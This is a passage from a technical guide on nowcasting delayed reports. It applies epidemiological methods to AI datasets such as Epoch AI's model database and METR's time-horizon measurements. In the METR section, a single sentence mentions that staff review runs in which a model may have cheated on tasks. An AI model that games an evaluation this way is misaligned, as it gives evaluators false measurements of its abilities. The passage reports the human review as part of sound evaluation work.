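Estimating delays from all the records together is more obvious but gives the wrong answer. In the example, 102 of the 155 records arrived in the month of the event, which suggests a first-month completeness of 66%, not 50%. The resulting nowcasts are 40, 43, 48 and 46, so April still appears to fall.

The error comes from right truncation. All 30 April records appear to have been reported quickly because the slower ones have not arrived yet. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews the methods for handling this.

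The standard correction changes the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given delay pattern. Let f(d) be the probability that a report takes d months, and F(a) the probability that it takes a months or fewer. Let T be the present month and t the month of the event. An event can be in the file today only if its delay is T − t or less, so an observed delay d should contribute

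f(d) / F(T − t)

to the likelihood, rather than f(d) alone. The forecaster multiplies these terms over all records and looks for the delay pattern that makes the product largest. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses the label "naive" for the estimate that leaves out the denominator.

In the example, a January record with a one-month delay contributes f(1)/F(3), which equals f(1) because all reports arrive within three months. A March record with the same delay contributes f(1)/F(1), because March records have had only one month to appear. An April record contributes f(0)/F(0), which equals 1 for any delay pattern. The 30 April records therefore provide no information about delays, but the naive method counts them as 30 fast reports.

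Kalbfleisch and Lawless developed this approach for AIDS data in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment* (1989). People entered those records only when they were diagnosed with AIDS and researchers traced the infection back to a blood transfusion, so anyone infected but not yet ill was missing. Their *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (1991) extended the method to delays that vary with a person's characteristics.

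Lawless showed in 1994 that the best estimate has a simple form, which Höhle and an der Heiden set out. For each delay d, take only the months old enough to have reached it. Among their records with a delay of d or less, find the share with a delay of exactly d, and call it g(d). In the example:

- g(1) = 37/109 = 0.339
- g(2) = 12/78 = 0.154
- g(3) = 4/40 = 0.100

Completeness in the first month is then (1 − 0.339) × (1 − 0.154) × (1 − 0.100) = 0.503, and dividing April's 30 records by 0.503 gives 60, the same estimate as the chain ladder. The two methods agree because, as *Nowcast-It* shows, 1 − g(d) is one divided by the growth factor. For example, 1 − 0.339 is 72/109, or 1/1.514. Completing a triangle by hand therefore already corrects for right truncation. The chain ladder also matches a standard statistical model, described in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting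 delay* (2019), in which each cell is a random count whose average is the month's true number of events times the probability of that delay.

Writing out the likelihood is still useful when records have exact dates and the forecaster wants to fit a smooth delay curve in days, or when there are too few records to fill the cells of a triangle. The Bayesian models that put intervals around a nowcast also start from the likelihood.

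Delays longer than the data cover cannot be estimated with any version of the likelihood. The triangle estimates the probability that a report arrives within a month, given that it arrives within three. Seaman and colleagues discuss this limit and note that it matters most early in an epidemic. A database that is a year old contains no evidence about 18-month delays, so extending a smooth curve past one year means guessing the shape of the delay distribution.

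Truncation differs from *censoring*, where a forecaster knows a record exists but is still waiting for part of it. A model missing from Epoch AI's database is truncated, while one listed without a training compute figure is censored. The censored model is still useful evidence, because the delay in adding its figure must be at least as long as the wait so far. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that dropping censored records has the same effect as truncating the data. Estimating the delay from only the models that have compute figures will therefore make it look too short.

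### Why delays look short while events are growing

Growth makes the error worse. Reports that arrive today come from events at many different dates. If events are growing at a steady rate r, there were fewer of them d months ago than there are now, by a factor of e^(−rd). Among the events reported today, a delay of d therefore appears in proportion to

f(d) × e^(−rd)

and long delays are under-represented, because they trace back to a time when there was less to report.

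Suppose that delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 6 months, so that a sixth of the outstanding reports arrive each month, and that events double every year. The growth rate r is then ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 a month. Multiplying the delay and growth exponentials gives another exponential with a rate of 1/6 + 0.058 = 0.224 a month, so reports arriving today have an average delay of 1/0.224, or about 4.5 months. The table shows how this apparent average changes with the growth rate.

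| Growth in events | Apparent average delay (true average 6 months) |
|---|---|
| Halving every year | 9.2 months |
| No change | 6.0 months |
| Doubling every year | 4.5 months |
| Doubling every 6 months | 3.5 months |
| Doubling every 3 months | 2.5 months |

Waiting for more data doesn't help while growth continues. Under steady growth, the reports arriving each day have the same mix of delays, so the average over the whole file stays at 4.5 months however long the file becomes.

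A forecaster who took the 4.5-month figure at face value would correct too little. For events one month old, the figure implies that 20% of reports have arrived. The true share is 15%, so the nowcast is 24% too low. For events a year old, the nowcast is only 7% too low, so the corrected series still bends downwards at the end.

Early COVID-19 research faced the same effect. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) estimated an average of 4.84 days from infection to symptoms, assuming that infections were growing by about 25% a day. With the paper's fitted distribution, the formula above gives an apparent average of about 3.5 days among people who fell ill on the same day.

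To avoid this bias, *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends grouping events by when they happened and following them forward, with a correction for truncation, instead of grouping reports by when they arrived and looking back. The rows of a reporting triangle already group events by when they happened and follow them forward.

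### Counting by event date or by report date

A forecaster who can't build a reporting triangle has to choose which date to count by. The example above, where events double every year and delays average 6 months, continues here with a true rate today of 100 events a month.

| Months ago | True rate | Raw count by event date | Count by report date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| 12 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
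| 8 | 63 | 46 | 47 |
| 4 | 79 | 39 | 59 |
| 1 | 94 | 14 | 70 |

The raw count by event date is accurate for the distant past, but it peaks about eight months ago and then collapses. A reader would see a boom that ended, when events have in fact never stopped doubling. The count by report date is always 74% of the true rate, so it has the right growth rate at a lower level. It matches the true series from about five months earlier. (The share is the average of e^(−rd) over all delays, which for exponential delays is 1/(1 + 6r).)

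This makes report dates a good check on a nowcast's growth rate. Counts by report date need no correction for right truncation, because the number of records added in March is fixed once March ends. In the constructed triangle, the April diagonal gives 30 + 15 + 6 + 4 = 55 reports, slightly below the nowcast of 60 incidents, as expected when incidents are rising. Earlier diagonals can't be used for this comparison because they leave out reports about events before January.

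Counts by report date give the right growth rate only if growth is steady and delays are stable. If events in the example stayed at 100 a month from today, monthly reports would still rise from 74 to 91 over the next six months as older events came in. A forecaster would see 22% growth even though events were flat. Special searches like Atherton's also inflate these counts. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* treats report-date counts as useful for predicting how many reports will come in, and event-date counts as the real picture of an outbreak.

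Detecting a turning point, such as a slowdown in releases last quarter, requires a corrected count by event date, and the newest month is too uncertain to settle the question alone. If the corrected event-date series slows while the report-date series keeps growing, either the slowdown is too recent to appear in the reports or the triangle's correction is too small. The next two or three months of reports will usually show which explanation is right.

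## Modelling delays that are uncertain or changing

The chain ladder gives one corrected number for each recent month. That may be enough for a disease with thousands of cases a day. But monthly counts of AI incidents or notable models are often only a few dozen, so the true total can be far from the estimate by chance.

Suppose an analyst has 8 events on file for the newest month and knows that, on average, half of a month's events have arrived by now. Dividing 8 by 0.5 gives 16. But a month with 12 events could well have produced 8 early reports, and so could a month with 22. To weigh the possibilities, assume that each event has had a 50% chance of arriving, independently of the others. Start from a flat prior, which treats every possible total as equally likely before the count comes in. The probability of a total of N, for any N from 8 upwards, is then proportional to

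C(N, 8) × 0.5^N

where C(N, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 events out of N. This distribution has a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of about 4, and 95% of it lies between 10 and 27. The mean is above 16 because the total can't be below 8 but has no upper limit.

For any count n and completeness q, the mean is (n + 1)/q − 1 and the standard deviation is √((n + 1)(1 − q))/q. The analyst doesn't know q exactly either, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

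| Completeness | 8 divided by completeness | Mean total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 16 | 17 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 14 | 3.2 |

Giving the three rows equal weight leaves the mean at about 17.5 but raises the standard deviation to 5.5. With 800 recorded events instead of 8, chance adds an error of only about 2.5%, but mistaking 40% completeness for 50% still makes the estimate 20% too low. Uncertain delays therefore cause most of the error when counts are large, while chance also matters when they are small.

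Real AI counts are small. Atherton's roundup of the AI Incident Database lists 15 July 2026 incidents that editors had added by the end of that month. If the month was half complete, the formula gives a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 5.7. If it was 70% complete, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.1. The database's monthly completeness is unknown, so a nowcast for July has to cover both cases.

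### The standard model, part by part

Statisticians usually handle both uncertainties at once with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. It estimates the event rates and the delay probabilities together, and each has a probability distribution of its own instead of a single value. For n(t,d), the number of events from period t that arrive after a delay of d, a common version is:

- n(t,d) follows a negative binomial distribution with mean λ(t) × p(t,d)
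- log λ(t) = log λ(t−1) + a random step
- the p(t,d) for each period add up to 1

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events in period t, and p(t,d) is the probability that an event from that period is reported after a delay of d. The software searches for combinations of rates and delay probabilities that fit the reporting triangle's cells that have had time to fill. For each plausible combination, it simulates the missing cells and adds them to the records already received. The spread of the resulting totals gives the interval around the nowcast.

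The negative binomial distribution allows counts to vary more than the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean. Under the Poisson, a cell with a mean of 10 has a standard deviation of 3.2. The negative binomial adds μ²/r to the variance, where μ is the mean and a larger r brings the distribution closer to the Poisson. At r = 3, the same cell has a standard deviation of 6.6. In *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, the negative binomial gave smaller errors than the Poisson, and its 95% intervals contained the true count more often. Sparse data contain little information about r, so the width of the interval depends largely on the analyst's prior. For its influenza data, *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* used a prior centred on r = 3, and all of its 95% intervals contained the final count, which suggests that they were too wide.

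The random step in log λ(t) makes the rate follow a *random walk*, which lets it drift but makes sudden jumps unlikely. The model can therefore use earlier months to help estimate the rate when the newest month's count is thin. Suppose earlier months put the rate at exactly 12 events a month, with half arriving at once on average. The model then expects 6 more events, however many have already arrived. With 8 on file the nowcast is 14, compared with 17 under the flat prior. With none on file it is 6, compared with zero under the chain ladder. In practice the rate is uncertain too, so the newest count also changes the estimate of the rate.

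The drawback of a random walk is that its expected change is zero. If events double every year and almost no reports have arrived for the last six months, the model keeps its estimate of the current rate near the level of six months ago, which is 29% too low. Reports that have already arrived reduce this error, but they don't always remove it. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* found that nowcasts were biased with a random walk on the expected number of symptom onsets. A prior that follows the recent trend reduced the bias, although some remained during exponential growth or decline. Many AI series are growing exponentially, so a trend-following prior is the better starting point for them.

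A model can use the same delay probabilities for every period, so that each record in the triangle helps to estimate one shared pattern. It can also let the probabilities vary by period to allow for a backlog or a new data-entry system, include calendar effects for weekends, holidays or a yearly conference, and use a separate pattern for each type of event to allow for some types arriving faster. Each addition means estimating more parameters from the same records.

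Letting delays vary also makes the newest month harder to interpret. Only one of its cells has been filled, and the expected count in that cell depends only on the product of the rate and the first delay probability. A count of 8 fits a rate of 16 with 50% arriving at once, or a rate of 20 with 40%. The estimate then depends on how much the prior allows the rate and the delays to change from month to month.

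### How the model developed

Höhle and an der Heiden published two Bayesian models in 2014, based on Germany's *E. coli* outbreak. In the simpler one, the delay pattern stays fixed within a moving window of recent days. The method draws 100 or more plausible delay patterns. For each pattern, it calculates how complete each day's data are and the probability of every possible total, then it averages those probabilities across the patterns. This is the same calculation as the three-row average above, with many more rows and a better prior.

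Their other model adds a smooth epidemic curve and a change in delays on a known date, 23 May 2011, when officials asked for faster reporting of suspected cases. The change applies to every report that arrived from that day on, including reports of people who entered hospital earlier. A model that changed delays only for people admitted after 23 May would have missed the faster arrival of older cases. The same rule would suit an AI database whose editors hire more staff, since the extra staff would shrink the backlog as well as shorten the wait for new incidents.

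van de Kassteele, Eilers and Wallinga (2019), in *Nowcasting the Number of New Symptomatic Cases During Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, dropped the separate rate and delay pattern. They treated the triangle as a surface with event date along one side and delay along the other, smoothed it, and extended it into the empty corner. Their fitting method is fast because it avoids simulation. On a large Dutch measles outbreak, they report accurate predictions even with very little information. *Bayesian Nowcasting with Laplacian-P-Splines* later turned the approach into a Bayesian one that still needs less computing than simulation.

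*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* added the random walk in 2020. The paper compared its model with the simpler, fixed-delay version of Höhle and an der Heiden's approach on 989 weeks of dengue fever in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of influenza-like illness in the United States. About 4% of dengue cases entered the data in the week they began, compared with 82% of influenza-like cases.

| Data and measure | Model with random walk | Höhle and an der Heiden's model |
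|---|---|---|
| Dengue: weeks with a nowcast | 100% | 55% |
| Dengue: relative error | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| Dengue: final counts inside 95% interval | 85% | 90% |
| Influenza: relative error | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Influenza: final counts inside 95% interval | 100% | 0% |

The dengue errors and intervals cover only weeks with at least one early report, because the older model makes no nowcast without one. The random walk made a large difference where early reports were scarce, but it made no difference to accuracy where most cases were reported at once. The older model was slightly closer on influenza, but its intervals were so narrow that none contained the final count. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because its developers ran the test and left out the older approach's options for a smooth curve and changing delays.

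The dengue data also showed a weakness of the new model. Early reports rose by 16 in one week of August 1998 and by 17 in one week of August 2010, though in the ten weeks before each rise they had changed by only about 2 a week. The nowcasts for both weeks were far too high, and the model corrected itself a week later. When only 4% of events are reported immediately, each early report stands for about 25 events, so an ordinary burst of prompt reporting looks like an outbreak.

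Both models also need a window, which is the amount of history they use. Short windows adapt quickly when delays change, but they leave less data for estimating how much the rate drifts. On the dengue data, a 5-week window gave a relative error of 7.4, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for windows of 12 weeks or more. In New York City, where half of all COVID-19 cases reached the health department within 2 days, a 2-week window beat a 3-week one. A window for AI data must be at least as long as the maximum delay. If the maximum delay is a year, editors may well change how they work within a single window.

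*Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets delays vary over time and by weekday. The free R package epinowcast is similarly flexible, and NobBS provides the random-walk model. Among the simpler methods, *Nowcast-It* uses closed formulas with no priors or simulation and adjusts to changing delays only through its window. baselinenowcast (Johnson and colleagues, *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*) puts intervals around a chain-ladder estimate.

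### A live test on hospital data

Developers usually test nowcasting models on past data, where they can adjust their choices after seeing the results. Wolffram and colleagues ran their German study live and registered the plan in advance. Every day, the eight teams issued hospitalisation estimates with intervals for that day and the previous 28, and Wolffram and colleagues scored them against the data as they stood on 8 August 2022. On the day itself, the official figure typically included 50–60% of the eventual total, close to the 50% in the examples here.

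The intervals were the models' weak point. Most teams' 95% intervals contained the final figure much less than 95% of the time. For days four weeks back, a few models' intervals contained hardly any of the final figures. Few reports were still to come for those days, so the intervals were narrow, and the small bias from cutting off delays too early was enough to make them miss.

The two models with the most realistic intervals based them on past errors. A team using this approach reruns its model on earlier versions of the data, compares each old nowcast with the data that later arrived, and uses the differences to set the width of new intervals. Past errors include the effect of wrong assumptions, whereas model-based intervals include only the uncertainty that the model's assumptions allow. One team switched to this approach after the study and its coverage improved, although its intervals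 stayed too narrow. The simple multiplier model scored well mainly because of its intervals, as its central estimates were less accurate than those of most models.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, nowcast smaller groups separately and combined them as if their errors were independent and would partly cancel out. This made the national interval too narrow. When the team reran the model with strongly correlated errors, coverage improved. A forecaster who adds nowcasts for several AI companies or countries faces the same problem. The same editors enter the data for all of them, so the errors are correlated.

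The study also averaged the teams' estimates. For the most recent week, this mean *ensemble* beat every individual model, and it rarely ranked near the bottom for any state or age group. It was also available on days when technical faults stopped some of the models. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the models share. Most teams had cut off delays too early, so the average nowcast was too low.

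The best single model nationally removed about 90% of the error in the uncorrected figures, compared with roughly 80% for most others. It allowed for longer delays than the other models and also used the number of positive tests, assuming that a constant share of infected people would go to hospital. When the milder Omicron variant arrived in January 2022, that share fell and the model's nowcasts became too high. The other models did not have this error because they used only the hospital data.

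They did worse when delays changed. After the Easter weekend of 2022, fewer early reports than usual had arrived, so the combined nowcast for 19 April was considerably too low. The next day, one team's model gave an extremely wide interval for the state of Lower Saxony, probably because delays were changing rapidly. This widened the interval of the ensemble that averaged the models, but barely changed the ensemble that took their median. A median is safer when some models may fail badly, though it offers little protection with only two or three models.

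### Nowcasting shares

Some questions about AI concern shares more than totals, such as which developers' models businesses use, or what fraction of new models are open-weight. Epidemiologists face a very similar problem with virus variants, because laboratories sequence only a small sample of infections and the results arrive weeks later. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate each variant's share of infections.

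Unlike totals, shares can be right on average even when reports are late, if records for every category arrive equally fast, because the same fraction is missing from each. Otherwise the shares are biased. For example, if two developers each gain 100 business customers in a month, and a database has so far recorded 80 of one developer's and 40 of the other's, the true 50–50 split looks like 67–33.

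Small samples add noise even when delays are equal. With three records, the only possible shares are 0, a third, two thirds and 1. In an example dated 19 February 2025, MacArthur and colleagues show a variant that seemed to jump from under 25% to 50% of US infections outside California in the last week of data. After the remaining sequences arrived, the rise was much more gradual. In California, the final week had only one sequence, so two other variants appeared to collapse.

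The study's baseline model assumes that each variant's odds relative to the others change by a constant factor per unit of time, and it estimates that factor. A variant whose odds double every month would go from 25% of infections to 40%, 57% and 73% over three months. The baseline pools sequences from the whole country and gives the same shares for every state.

From October 2024 to June 2025, MacArthur and colleagues compared this baseline with five other models, scoring each against the sequences available 90 days later. Outside California, none of the models clearly beat it. The closest let growth differ by state but kept the states' estimates near each other. A model based on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, was consistently worse, possibly because its developers had built it to forecast weeks ahead. In California, two models from the state health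 department had errors 1% and 2% lower than the baseline's, probably because the department had more and fresher data.

Pooling did well because most states had little data. California provided 9,220 sequences over the period, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska provided one each. All the models did worst when a new variant had just appeared, which is when a nowcast would be most useful. MacArthur and colleagues note that the baseline has done less well since the test ended, so its lead may not last.

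The study suggests a way to nowcast AI market shares, but its accuracy figures can't be assumed to apply to AI. Companies or models would replace variants, and countries or industries would replace states. A forecaster could begin with one pooled estimate and allow differences between industries only where there are plenty of records. The assumption that the odds grow steadily may be less safe for AI products than for viruses, since a company can make a new model its default and move millions of users in a day.

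The categories also have to stay fixed. Scientists split some variants into new ones during the study, so a sequence's label could change after a team had submitted its nowcast. MacArthur and colleagues therefore scored every nowcast with the labels in use when the team made it. Each week they chose up to nine of the most common variants that made up at least 1% of recent sequences, and grouped the rest as "other". The same rule would work for AI products, with a new product staying in "other" until it had enough users for an estimate.

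### Applying the models to AI data

Modelling separate delay patterns for prominent and obscure models is most useful for Epoch AI's database, because its staff add prominent models much sooner. In a constructed example, a normal month has 20 prominent and 60 obscure models, and by the end of the month the database holds 90% of the prominent ones and 30% of the obscure ones.

| | Prominent | Obscure | Total |
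|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month: on file at month's end | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Normal month: eventual total | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| This month: on file at month's end | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| This month: nowcast with separate delays | 30 | 30 | 60 |

From the usual 36 records, a model with one shared delay pattern gives the usual nowcast of 80. A model with a separate pattern for each group gives 60. The first estimate is a third too high because this month's records come mostly from the group with shorter delays.

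Using a separate delay pattern for each group makes the estimates less precise. With nine obscure models recorded at 30% completeness, the group's estimate has a standard deviation of about 9, even if the 30% is exactly right, compared with only about 2 for the prominent group. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each group its own delays but pulls groups with few records towards the overall pattern. Wilsens and colleagues go further, using machine learning models to predict delays from the characteristics of each group and period. Their method suits data with many such characteristics and enough records to learn from, which few AI databases have yet.

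Whatever the method, the groups should be defined by something known at release, such as the developer. If "prominent" means widely cited, a model may change groups a year after release. Older months then contain more prominent models than they did at the time, and the delay estimates for both groups are wrong.

The basic model assumes that the cells of the triangle are independent once the rates and delays are known. Batch entry breaks this assumption because when staff enter 40 old models in one afternoon, cells for many release months rise together. A negative binomial can widen the intervals for single cells, but it can't represent this shared cause. An effect for each reporting month could represent it, but this adds one unknown per month, and the newest month's effect is hard to distinguish from a real rise in releases.

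It is usually better to find out about batches from the people who create them. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* could build changes in processing into its model as they happened, because the team worked alongside the staff who processed the data. When editors publish notes on their searches, as Atherton does, outsiders can do something similar by leaving the batch out when estimating delays and adding it back to the past months afterwards. In the earlier example, where a special search added 15 incidents, this brings April's nowcast back down from 75 to 60. With the batch added back, January to March become 45, 52 and 61. April hasn't had the same search, so it is fairer to compare it with the earlier months' figures without the extra incidents, which are 40, 47 and 56.

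Evidence from epidemics gives little reason to start with a complex model. The simple multiplier did well in Germany, and in the United States a single pooled estimate matched more detailed ones. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* recommends its chain-ladder method as a usable default and as a benchmark that more elaborate models should beat. A Bayesian model is worth the extra work when many recent periods have no early reports, when the analyst knows the date of a change in reporting, or when groups have clearly different delays and enough records to estimate them.

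The choice of method may depend on how far back the saved vintages go. By default, the baseline method uses a history three times as long as the maximum delay, half of it to estimate delays and half to measure past errors. For a database with delays of up to a year, that means 36 months of event dates with known report dates, though the method can run on about 15. A forecaster with less history can fit a Bayesian model, but the priors will strongly influence the estimates. The random-walk model's prior on dengue delays had the same weight as 10 observed cases. That is negligible beside thousands of real cases, but it would supply a sixth of the evidence in a triangle of 50 AI incidents. With so few records, the forecaster should rerun the model with different priors and publish the range of results.

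## Estimating trends and the frontier when recent models are missing

Late reports make recent counts too low, but their effect on averages depends on which records are late. In Epoch AI's database, these are mostly obscure models, which tend to be small, so the average model size for recent months is too high.

In a hypothetical month, developers release 20 models, five trained with 10^26 operations and 15 with 10^24. Training compute varies so widely that analysts usually average the exponents, which here gives (5 × 26 + 15 × 24) / 20 = 24.5. By the end of the month, the database holds all five large models but only five of the small ones, so its average exponent is (5 × 26 + 5 × 24) / 10 = 25.

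| Statistic | All 20 models | The 10 on file |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 20 | 10 |
| Average exponent | 24.5 | 25 |
| Ordinary mean | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Median | 10^24 | anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Largest | 10^26 | 10^26 |

A half-point rise in the exponent multiplies the value by about 3. If developers released the same 20 models every month, the charted averages would stay flat for years and then triple at the end.

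Epoch AI's "notable" label also leaves mostly expensive models in the sample for the last few months. According to the *Inclusion* page, a model counts as notable as soon as its training cost passes $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. A cheap model can qualify through citations, but it needs over 5,000, which usually takes years.

Waiting fixes both problems, but a third bias remains. When a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute. Even when a month's data are complete, the database's average compute is therefore higher than the average across all the models developers released.

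Records, such as the largest training run so far, have the opposite bias. Adding a missing model can raise a record but can't lower it, so an incomplete dataset gives a record that is either right or too low. Large models are added first, which reduces this bias, but Epoch AI leaves a record-breaking model out of its chart until staff have estimated its compute.

### How one late addition changes the frontier

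Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was in the top 10 by training compute at release. Adding a model to the dataset late can therefore change the labels of other models, even if their own data stays the same.

The constructed example below uses a top 3 to keep it short. At the start of the year, the three largest models had used 10, 8 and 6 units of compute. Developers then released four more models, but the one released in February entered the database only in the autumn.

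| Released | Compute | Label before the late addition | Label after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 9 | not on file | frontier (2nd) |
| March | 7 | frontier (3rd) | none (4th) |
| April | 20 | frontier (1st) | frontier (1st) |
| May | 8.5 | frontier (3rd) | none (4th) |

Adding one model late cut the year's frontier models from three to two and raised their average compute from 11.8 units to 14.5. Only models that were released after the added model and used less compute can lose the frontier label this way. A forecaster who compares frontier lists from two vintages should expect some models on the older list to be missing from the newer one, and should recalculate the labels from the compute column.

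The compute figures are rough. Epoch AI rates an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" if within 10, and "Speculative" if within 30. The March model's 7 units and the 8 units of the model above it differ by much less than a factor of 3, so the label of a model near the cutoff is partly a guess.

Keeping only the best estimates creates a different gap. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a trend to Epoch AI's frontier models, excluding estimates rated below "Confident", and found that training compute doubled every 5.3 months (95% interval 5.1 to 5.5). The paper appeared in February 2026, but the newest of its 47 models dates from August 2024, probably in large part because of the filter. If the trend continued, compute grew about tenfold in those 18 months. The narrow interval reflects how closely the 47 models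 follow a line and doesn't account for the missing models.

### How long METR takes to measure a model

The table covers the models released from mid-November 2025 that METR had measured by the end of April 2026. Each model's report date is the day METR added it to its time horizons page, according to the page's update log. The event date is the model's release date, which comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* for several models and from developers' announcements for the rest.

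| Model | Released | Added by METR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
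| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

The log's dates may be off by a day or so. METR opened the page on 6 February 2026, so it must have added the earlier entries retroactively, and the entry for GPT-5 is dated one day before the model's release.

METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks, adjusting the software that gives it tools. They then launch six runs on each main task. The runs should finish in about a day, but equipment and tasks break, and staff have to restart runs. Several people then review runs in which the model may have cheated. A delay of zero days therefore means that METR started before the release, as it must have with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

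Open-weight models can take longer to set up because METR has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no data, to protect its private tasks.

METR says it skips some models because its capacity is limited, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. It also measures some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. A copy of the page from August 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The newest entry in the log, from 8 May, was still Claude Mythos Preview, which METR marked as an early version.

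### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The table leaves out models that METR hasn't measured yet, so a typical delay calculated from the table alone is too short. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study survival times, includes these incomplete, or censored, delays.

The method goes through the delays from shortest to longest. At each one, it calculates the share of models METR measured at that point, out of those that had waited at least that long. Multiplying the shares METR did *not* measure, up to a given delay, gives the chance that a model is still waiting after that delay. A censored model counts as waiting until its record ends, and then leaves the calculation.

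On 21 March 2026, METR had measured six of the eight models in the table. GPT-5.4 had been out for 16 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 30.

| Delay | Models that had waited this long | Measured at this delay | Chance of still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 15 days | 7 | 2 | 88% × 5/7 = 63% |
| 25 days | 4 | 1 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 55 days | 2 | 1 | 47% × 1/2 = 23% |
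| 77 days | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The chance that a model is still unmeasured falls below half at 25 days, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median delay is 25 days. Leaving out the two models still waiting would give a median of 20 days. Once METR had measured all eight, the median was 30.5 days, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate was closer but still too low.

By August, three more models were waiting. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* shows that GPT-5.5 was public by late April, so it had waited over three months. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 also came out in the spring. With all three included, 6 of 11 models were still waiting after 36 days and 4 of 11 after 55, so the median delay is 55 days.

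Eleven models are too few to estimate the delay precisely. The estimate also assumes that the models still waiting to be measured resemble those METR had already measured. That is doubtful because the strongest new models were the most likely to exceed 16 hours, beyond which METR's existing tasks are unreliable. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still described the plot as ending with Mythos. So 55 days describes METR's pace while its tasks could still measure new models, and from May 2026 the delay was much longer.

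### From a delay to a level

Suppose the time horizon of the best public model doubles every T months, and the best measured model came out L months ago. The present frontier is then about

2^(L/T) × the last measured horizon

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, with a gap of a month and a half, the best public model's horizon would be about a third longer than the best measured one (2^(1.5/3.6) ≈ 1.33). Developers also have unreleased models, which this formula doesn't cover.

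| Time since the last measured model came out | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 55 days | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| 3 months | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 1.91 | 2.63 | 3.17 |

The first two doubling times are METR's January 2026 estimates for the whole series and for models since 2023.

L is the age of the last measured frontier model on the day of the forecast, which is usually longer than METR's delay. METR took 25 days to publish a figure for Opus 4.5 and added no other model until 3 February, so L rose from 25 days to 71 over that period. When Cotra made the forecast on 14 January, L was 51 days, and the formula extrapolates a five-hour horizon to 6 hours at the slow doubling time or 6.5 hours at the 131-day one.

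Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With the 131-day doubling time, the formula predicts a horizon of about 7.8 hours for a frontier model on the day Opus 4.6 came out. This is well below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, but inside METR's very wide interval. The formula estimates the trend, and a single model can be far above or below it.

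Measurement uncertainty is also larger than most of these corrections. METR (2026) says its error bars have typically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A correction of 1.33 is still worth making, because a missing model always leaves the frontier estimate too low, while noise can push it either way. The correction reaches a factor of 2 when L equals T. By early October 2026, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the correction in the table is about 3.2 at the fastest doubling time.

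Measurement noise also inflates records. Suppose several models have the same true horizon and each has an independent measurement error with a 95% range of a factor of 2 either way. The best of two measurements will be about 22% above the true value on average, and the best of three about 35%. With three close rivals, this bias roughly cancels a lag correction of 1.33. METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the real bias is smaller. A forecaster can reduce it by applying the formula to a trend line fitted through the frontier models instead of to the highest single measurement, and taking L from the release date of the last one measured.

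The formula also treats every doubling of the time horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the assumption is safer for current models than for those of 2023, which had shorter time horizons.

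### When missing models change the slope

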